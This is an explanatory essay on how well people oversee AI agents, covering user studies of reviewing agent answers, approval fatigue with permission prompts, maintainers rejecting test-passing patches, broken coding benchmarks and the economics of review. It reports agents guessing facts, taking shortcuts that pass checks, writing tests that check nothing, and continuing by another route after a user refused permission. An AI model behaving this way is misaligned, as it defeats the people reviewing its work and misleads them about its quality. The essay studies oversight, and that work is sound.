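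A flowchart of an agent's steps is a bad way to find a mistake inside one of them. In the aquarium task, a flowchart could have shown the agent finding the pass prices, finding the ticket prices and subtracting, and it would have looked the same whether the agent had found the child's price or guessed it. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks sensible for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a user's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 53%. The participants who relied on the process seem to have given it far more weight than that.

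Supporting evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. But the evidence came only from pages the agent had visited. A participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

Hiding the process altogether isn't a good solution either. Some participants found the specification confusing because they couldn't tell how its items fitted together. When asked which display would best help them check an answer, participants ranked the original long record first on average.

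### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the team combined the specification and the full record in one display. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unresolved, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with something close to the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order across participants, asked them to take about five minutes per answer, and let them use the web freely.

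| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The entire gain came from two fewer false alarms, and people caught no additional errors.

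The team reported its results as effect sizes, which express the difference between two averages as a multiple of the usual spread between individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. Users took less time to catch an error (0.65) and were more confident after missing one (0.85).

The rise in confidence is the worrying result. With the ordinary display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so a company could have asked for a second check whenever a reviewer was unsure. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The green ticks may partly explain this, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the user still saw a tick.

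The study had only 12 participants, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the display's effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which leaves room for a moderate loss or a large gain, so the study neither found an improvement nor ruled one out. The interval for the time saved on caught errors also includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, and because it was one of several comparisons, the result could be due to chance. A larger study might find that the display helps, but on the present evidence a company has no reason to rely on it for catching errors.

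It would also have to generate the display automatically. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models could find, in records of real coding sessions, the decisions a user would want to check. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with a method designed to help them.

### Approving each action as it happens

Reviewing an agent's work afterward is too late if it has already deleted files or paid for tickets. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act. Magentic-UI asks before it does anything irreversible, and coding agents may ask dozens of times in a session.

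Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user will approve 99.9% of commands.

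In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research firm replaced one permission request during a coding study with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Some of it may have another cause, though, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes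 a similar drift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. They approved 30.1% of it at first and 36.8% later, while the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, drawing on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used the agent 750 times do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight is changing form rather than disappearing. That may be right, but frequent interruptions don't show that users interrupt when it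 matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

People who are generally careful can have this problem too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

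Most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user can't tell from the command alone whether it is safe. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route.

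Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it arrives once instead of 50 times. But reviewing the plan wouldn't have caught the aquarium error, because the plan was fine and the agent guessed the price later. Reviewing each permission request wouldn't have caught it either, since a sensible system doesn't ask permission to read a web page.

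### Checking an agent's work in a fly laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes the same difficulties among people with far more expertise in the task. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research work. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two aren't independent sources on oversight, but the laboratory cases add detail that the earlier paper lacks.

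One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by auditing the agent's work after it finished.

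Auditing like this takes time even for a simple task. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

To monitor an agent during a run, Passi and Singh recommend a few well-chosen signals instead of a scrolling log. In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they don't, he can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. The laboratory inspects its runs afterwards, but the plot illustrates what a live check could look like. The plot can miss some errors, however. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers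 them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the plot still looks right, but the labels no longer match the movement.

Steering means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to specify. If they gave the agent only the goal and the data, it had to invent more of the method, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. If they spelled out the steps, the run cost more because the agent used more tokens, and they did much of the intellectual work themselves, which reduced the benefit of delegating it.

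These cases show that expertise helps only when the expert looks in the right place, but they come from a single laboratory and don't show how common such errors are. Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. The third Magentic-UI study tested a similar feature, and people worked faster without catching more errors. Passi and Singh also advise employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. This addresses a different problem and may matter more, because a reviewer who is expected to approve work in two minutes won't find the proxy fly, however good the display is.

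### Judgements that users make along the way

Even if people are bad at checking an agent's work, software can't simply take over, because it needs a definition of a correct answer. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study often didn't have one when they started. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they had asked for once they saw the results. One participant noticed that the agent had returned five of the six relevant recipes and decided that five was enough.

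The aquarium's daily prices are the clearest case. Three people noticed them, and each wanted a different, reasonable calculation. Nobody could have written the right one into an automatic check beforehand, because the participants hadn't known there was a choice to make. The agent can ask, and participants liked it when it did, though they preferred to get all the questions at once. But asking about every small choice would bring back the endless requests that users already approve without reading.

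The list of assumptions may be more valuable than the accuracy figures suggest, because the third study used only questions with a single correct answer. It measured whether the list helped people catch mistakes, but not whether it helped them get what they wanted. Three of the study's twelve participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own.

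## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Programmers often know at least part of what they want in advance, and they can write it down as a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. A test for a function that shortens text might give it "hello" and the number 3 and check that it returns "hel". Once written, a test runs in a fraction of a second and can be repeated with almost no effort, so unit tests take the least time and effort of the common checks on code that agents write.

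Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A text-processing function might cut an emoji in half, because a computer can store one emoji as several characters, and a test with "hello" would not reveal it. Code can also pass its tests while being hard to read, ignoring the project's conventions, or breaking an untested part of the program. Tests can miss security flaws too. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, 57% of one agent's solutions on a security benchmark worked, but only 11.8% were secure.

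Developers of AI models have nevertheless relied heavily on unit tests to measure progress. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, is scored entirely by unit tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. Others already pass and should still pass after the fix, to guard against side effects. The agent can't see any of the tests, and its code has to pass them all.

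### What the maintainers would have merged

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked whether project maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR recruited four of them, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 reported problems. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and September 2025, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one.

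The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. So a rejection can reflect the reviewer's taste as much as the quality of the patch. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

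This correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the same model's adjusted score anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already in their project, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison.

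The models' acceptance rates averaged 35 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Its counts imply that about 57 of every 100 attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers accepted about 22 of those, or about 33 after the adjustment. The adjusted figure leaves 24 of the 57 rejected, so "roughly half" is slightly too high on average.

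The gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The Sphinx and pytest figures each depend on one person's judgement, and pytest's maintainer may simply be strict.

### Reasons for saying no

METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. The mildest was code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, the model sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there.

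Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project. For example, an agent might fix a monthly report by changing how a shared function writes dates, and an untested invoice page could then no longer read them.

The most serious rejections were for patches that passed the tests but didn't properly solve the problem. For example, users might report that a function crashes on empty lists and on lists with missing values. If the tests try only an empty list, an agent can fix that crash alone and pass. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to faults of this kind, so style doesn't explain all of them.

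In real projects, agents' fixes are also rejected for reasons that METR's set-up excluded. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common problem was that the fix was no longer relevant, for example because another pull request had already dealt with the issue. Poor implementation was the second most common.

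METR asked the maintainers how long each review took but did not publish the answers. The closest figures are in METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study in which its researchers reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered none ready to merge. Four had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had typically spent on the tasks. Four patches is a very small sample, and the tasks were much bigger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17.

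### One attempt, and older models

METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints.

The reviews also differed from real ones. Maintainers usually have continuous integration, a system that automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't provide it for old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

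The study provides much weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes judged by the tests and 8 minutes judged by the maintainers' decisions. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, gaps of this size close quickly. At that pace, a model would need 8 to 16 months to reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard. This is only a forecast, and METR says the data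 are too noisy to establish how quickly the maintainers' figure is rising.

### What has changed in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models, whose test scores are much higher than those of earlier models. Figures from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, imply that Claude Opus 5 solves about 97% of SWE-bench Verified.

The same generation of models does less well on benchmarks that also grade quality. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write 150 tasks and define what would stop them from merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these requirements scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark launched in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent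 description of a revised version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

Snorkel AI (2026) runs a similar benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, which counts "tasteful" solutions separately. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced one on 33 tasks (34.7%). At least one of the three did so on 55 tasks, so a team that tried several models could get acceptable code for more tasks, but it would have to read more patches.

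These scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the benchmarks use different tasks, and FrontierCode's designers made its tasks hard on purpose. There are signs that models are getting better at following a project's conventions. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, measures how often models use the framework's built-in functions without being told to, instead of writing their own versions, which can pass the same checks. Claude Fable 5.1 used the built-in functions in 41% of 63 runs, and no earlier model had exceeded 35%.

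### Working code that fails

Correct code can also fail its tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a change that would let a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. In one case, the developer's mathematical fix addressed three issues, and the tests checked all three although the description included only one.

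OpenAI had picked problems that models found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. But the roughly 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the total. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

METR's result assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. When METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, it found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems, but the sample was small and not random. If the tests reject more good patches than this sample suggests, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

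The audit also casts doubt on the recent high scores. A model that scores 97% on the benchmark must have passed more than 60 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. One explanation is that the models memorized some solutions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems were in its training data.

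OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description asked for a single space, while the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that an independent judge disputed 32.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts, compared with 1.4% for DeepSWE, whose developers wrote their own tasks and tests.

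Finding these flaws took a lot of skilled labour. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, but many flaws still got through. The later audit used at least six engineers per problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken. At half an hour per review, the engineers alone would have spent 715 hours. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

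### Tests that agents write themselves

Both benchmarks use tests written by human developers. In everyday work, an agent often writes the tests along with the code, so passing them may be weak evidence that the code is correct. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit check. A test without a check passes whatever the code outputs, unless the code crashes. Banik classified the tests by their syntax and may have missed some checks made elsewhere in the code.

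*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code. Only one fix in nine included a test of performance. For most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they were no evidence that the fix had worked. FrontierCode screens out such tests with a check that takes little extra work. It runs the agent's tests on the original code and rejects them unless they fail.

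### What a passed test saves the reviewer

By METR's unadjusted counts, a maintainer who read 100 patches without testing them first would accept about 22. Running the tests first takes almost no effort and removes 43 of the 100, so she reads 2.6 patches for each one she accepts instead of 4.5. But a patch that passes still has only a 39% chance of acceptance, which is far too low to merge it unread.

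Tests save a reviewer less reading as agents get better at passing them. If 97 patches in 100 pass, the tests remove only three, and she has to read the other 97, although more of them may now be acceptable. When a patch passes, she can still spend less time on the behaviour the tests cover, provided the tests are sound and the agent didn't write them to suit its own code.

Agent-written code that passes review seems to hold up reasonably well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and those from Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. All of these pull requests had passed whatever review each project applied, so the result doesn't show that projects can skip review. Counting reversals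 also misses flaws that nobody noticed within the 90 days.

How much code review is worthwhile also depends on the project. METR's maintainers look after large libraries that many other people use and change. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which discusses METR's results, automatically merges every pull request in a one-person project and fixes problems later, accepting worse code for faster progress.

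## Software companies where review limits deployment

A company with paying customers usually has someone read each change before merging it, unlike the owner of a one-person project. The reviewer's time and the damage from any mistakes they miss both reduce what the company saves by using the agent.

### When delegation saves time

Say a task takes an employee H minutes by hand. An agent takes M minutes to run, and a reviewer then spends R minutes on the result. A share q of the agent's outputs are flawed, and the reviewer misses a share m of the flawed ones.

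When she catches a flaw, she discards the work and does the task by hand, which takes another H minutes. This happens in a share q(1 − m) of tasks. When she misses one, in a share qm of tasks, the flawed work goes into use and costs the company L minutes on average. Delegation therefore saves time if

M + R + q(1 − m)H + qmL < H.

Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand and 2 minutes of an agent's time. The agent gets 30% of these tasks wrong, the reviewer misses 40% of the flawed results, and each miss costs 100 minutes. Redoing rejected work takes 0.3 × 0.6 × 60 = 10.8 minutes per task on average, and missed flaws cost 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 minutes. Adding the 2 minutes for the agent gives 24.8, which leaves about 35 minutes for review. A reviewer who needs 40 minutes would have been quicker doing the job herself. (Missing 40% isn't a pessimistic guess. With either display in the third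 Magentic-UI study, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers.)

The rule assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work. If she wrongly rejected a tenth of it, redoing those tasks would add 4.2 minutes. The rule also assumes that she redoes rejected work from scratch. METR's researchers thought they could repair four agent patches in about a third of the time the original work took. At that rate, rejected work would add 3.6 minutes per task instead of 10.8. Finally, the rule assumes that the employee's own work is flawless, which favors her.

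The loss from a missed flaw, L, matters more than any of these. If L is 1,000 minutes, missed flaws lose the company 120 minutes per task, and delegation can't save time however quick the review is. With a 20-minute review, the company breaks even only if the reviewer misses no more than about 7% of flawed results. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests judging how much review a change needs by what happens when it breaks, how long the code will stay in use and how many people have to understand it. Reviewing a colleague's code also teaches a team what the code does, a benefit that his last criterion points to and the rule leaves out.

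### How long a review takes

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, provides some of the few estimates of R and H for the same work. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 succeeded about 39% of the time. If an expert redoes every failed task, delegating takes about 360 minutes on average, 11% less than doing the work by hand. This assumes that reviewers catch every failure, so m is zero and L has no effect.

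On those figures, delegation breaks even when the model succeeds about 28% of the time. A newer model should save more. At an 80% success rate, the average falls to 194 minutes, more than half of it spent on review. Even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if experts still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Once a model is reliable enough, further improvements save time mainly if they give people a reason to check less.

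Review took about 27% as long as the work itself in *GDPval*. In the second Magentic-UI study, it took about as long as people estimated they would need to do the task themselves. The difference may be because reading a report is faster than writing one, whereas checking a ticket price means looking it up again. Neither ratio is a reliable guide to reviewing code. The company studies below are newer and cover code, but they measure how long a change waits for approval, including nights, weekends and meetings, rather than how long anyone spent reading it.

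### A company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company's attempt to get more work out of AI. The unnamed company has several hundred engineers and sells a customer support platform to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The engineers had unlimited use of commercial coding tools, first Cursor and then mainly Claude Code.

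The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The figures here come from the paper's third version (November 2026), whose estimates differ from those posted in July.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
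| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, and merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31-fold.

The typical pull request got bigger, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, the reverse of what would happen if the engineers had simply cut their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Judging by pull request titles, the number of bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total, although AI tools write titles in a more regular style than people do, which makes their work easier to classify. These figures don't show how useful the added code was.

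It is harder to say how much of the rise AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. The gain grew with use, reaching 46% at the level of use in April 2026, the paper's main estimate. Most of the remaining rise was a company-wide trend.

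Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These estimates are probably too low, because almost everyone's output was rising by early 2026 and the methods count that rise as a general trend over time rather than an effect of AI. The 46% estimate may be too high, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so part of the apparent benefit of heavy use may come from their already being productive.

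Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is still a small fraction of an engineer's salary, so M stayed small compared with R.

### How review kept up

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

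The table's percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If we apply the percentages to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. People were doing more careful review than before, but far too little to keep up with the growth in pull requests. Most of the added human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

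An approval without comments doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading the code. Even a careful reviewer may have nothing to add if the change is small and correct, or if an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points.

The waiting times show the same adjustment. In 2025, as the volume of pull requests outgrew reviewers' capacity, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026, but careful review did not return to its old speed. For pull requests that got a written human comment, the figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Fewer pull requests got this kind of review, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically.

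The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Both measures miss outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They also count only the flaws that somebody notices, and people who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice them.

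So the company kept review from limiting its output by changing what counted as review. In terms of the break-even rule, it cut R sharply without knowing how this affected m. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how accurate the automated reviewers were.

### Eight times the code and a fifth more releases

Customers don't get the code in a merged pull request until someone releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from writing lines of code to publishing a release. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

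The figures below are from the May 2026 edition. Developers who adopted interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches, produced 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Those who adopted autocomplete, the older kind of tool that suggests the next few lines, produced 228% more lines and 10% more releases.

The paper's headline result is that commits (saved bundles of changes) increased by 180% but releases by only 30%. The two figures cover slightly different tools. The 180% includes autonomous agents, which work alone until a task is done. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits increased by 140%, still far more than releases.

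Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern in the data by treating human effort as a weak link. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to include. If that effort stays the same, it limits how much of a large increase in code can get through. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

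For one stage, with equal weights on the two inputs, the model gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is how many times the machine's input has grown and h is how many times the human's has. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With human effort fixed (h = 1), doubling the machine's input raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 8.4, which is what a 741% increase means, raises output by about 26%. An infinite amount of code would also raise output by only 26%, to the nearest whole number. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling, and after that the human is the limit. If the company also increased human effort by half, the same 8.4 times as much code would yield 89% more output.

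The equal weights are only for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. With a weight of 0.4 on the machine's input, the 26% becomes 19%, and with 0.8 it becomes 71%. The full model has five of these steps in a row, with agents helping at several of them.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from how much the gains shrink between stages, so it isn't independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. Anything else that shrinks the gains would also lower the estimate. For example, if agents use three lines where a person would use one, lines of code overstate how much the early stages sped up. Developers may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, a real gain that a count of releases would miss.

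App stores help somewhat here because they record what users do. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four stores in the study. That makes it less likely that there is a large gain the release count doesn't show. It also suggests a limit unrelated to code review, since people have only so much time to try new apps.

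### Longer waits in more than 700 companies

GitHub's public data contain little information about software that companies write for internal use. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied 300 million work events from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026 (summarised in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests 23%, but the rate at which they completed tasks and major features showed no statistically significant change.

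The average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers also wrote 35% more comments per pull request, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled.

In a steady queue, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, so 23% more pull requests, each waiting 49% longer, leave about 83% more open at any moment. Engineers have to keep track of all of them, and the code a pull request builds on can change before the request is merged.

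However, a longer wait alone can't explain why companies finished no more features. If every change takes three and a half days longer to merge, features should be delayed by that long, and then the monthly count should rise along with the pull requests. Rework is a likely explanation for where the extra work went, since reviewers sent back many more changes. Reviewing may also have left employees less time to code, because the share of them doing reviews rose by 14%. Much of the added code may also have had little to do with features. Finally, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest gain.

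An earlier version of the study had different results. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, wrote that pull requests were moving through its customers' systems faster and that the early results showed no sign of damage to code quality. This is a vendor's interpretation, since Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams. The slowdown in the later version may be specific to agents, which that version separates from assistants that complete code while a person writes most of it.

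### When skipping review costs less

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory in which what happens to a task depends on two costs. The cost of automating the task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and models accumulate knowledge. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the result worked.

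Companies can safely automate tasks that are cheap both to automate and to verify, while people keep doing the tasks that are hard to automate. The worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and their number grows as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will deploy this work unchecked rather than wait for verification to get cheaper, because that is the rational choice for each company by itself.

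The break-even rule shows how this can happen. In the example from the start of this section, doing the task by hand takes 60 minutes, and delegating it with review takes 24.8 minutes plus the review time, R. A company can also delegate the task and skip the review. Every flaw then gets through, and the average time is M + qL = 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 32 minutes. Reviewing therefore saves time over skipping the review only if it takes less than about 7 minutes. If it takes 20, delegating with review takes 44.8 minutes, which is less than doing the task by hand but more than delegating without review.

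If each flaw causes a loss of 1,000 minutes, skipping review would use up 302 minutes, and a sensible company would go back to doing the task by hand. But if customers bear 900 of those minutes, in lost data or wasted time, the company loses only 100 and ships the work without review. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality and propose liability rules that would make companies pay for the damage. The prediction therefore holds only if mistakes do little damage or someone else bears the loss from serious ones.

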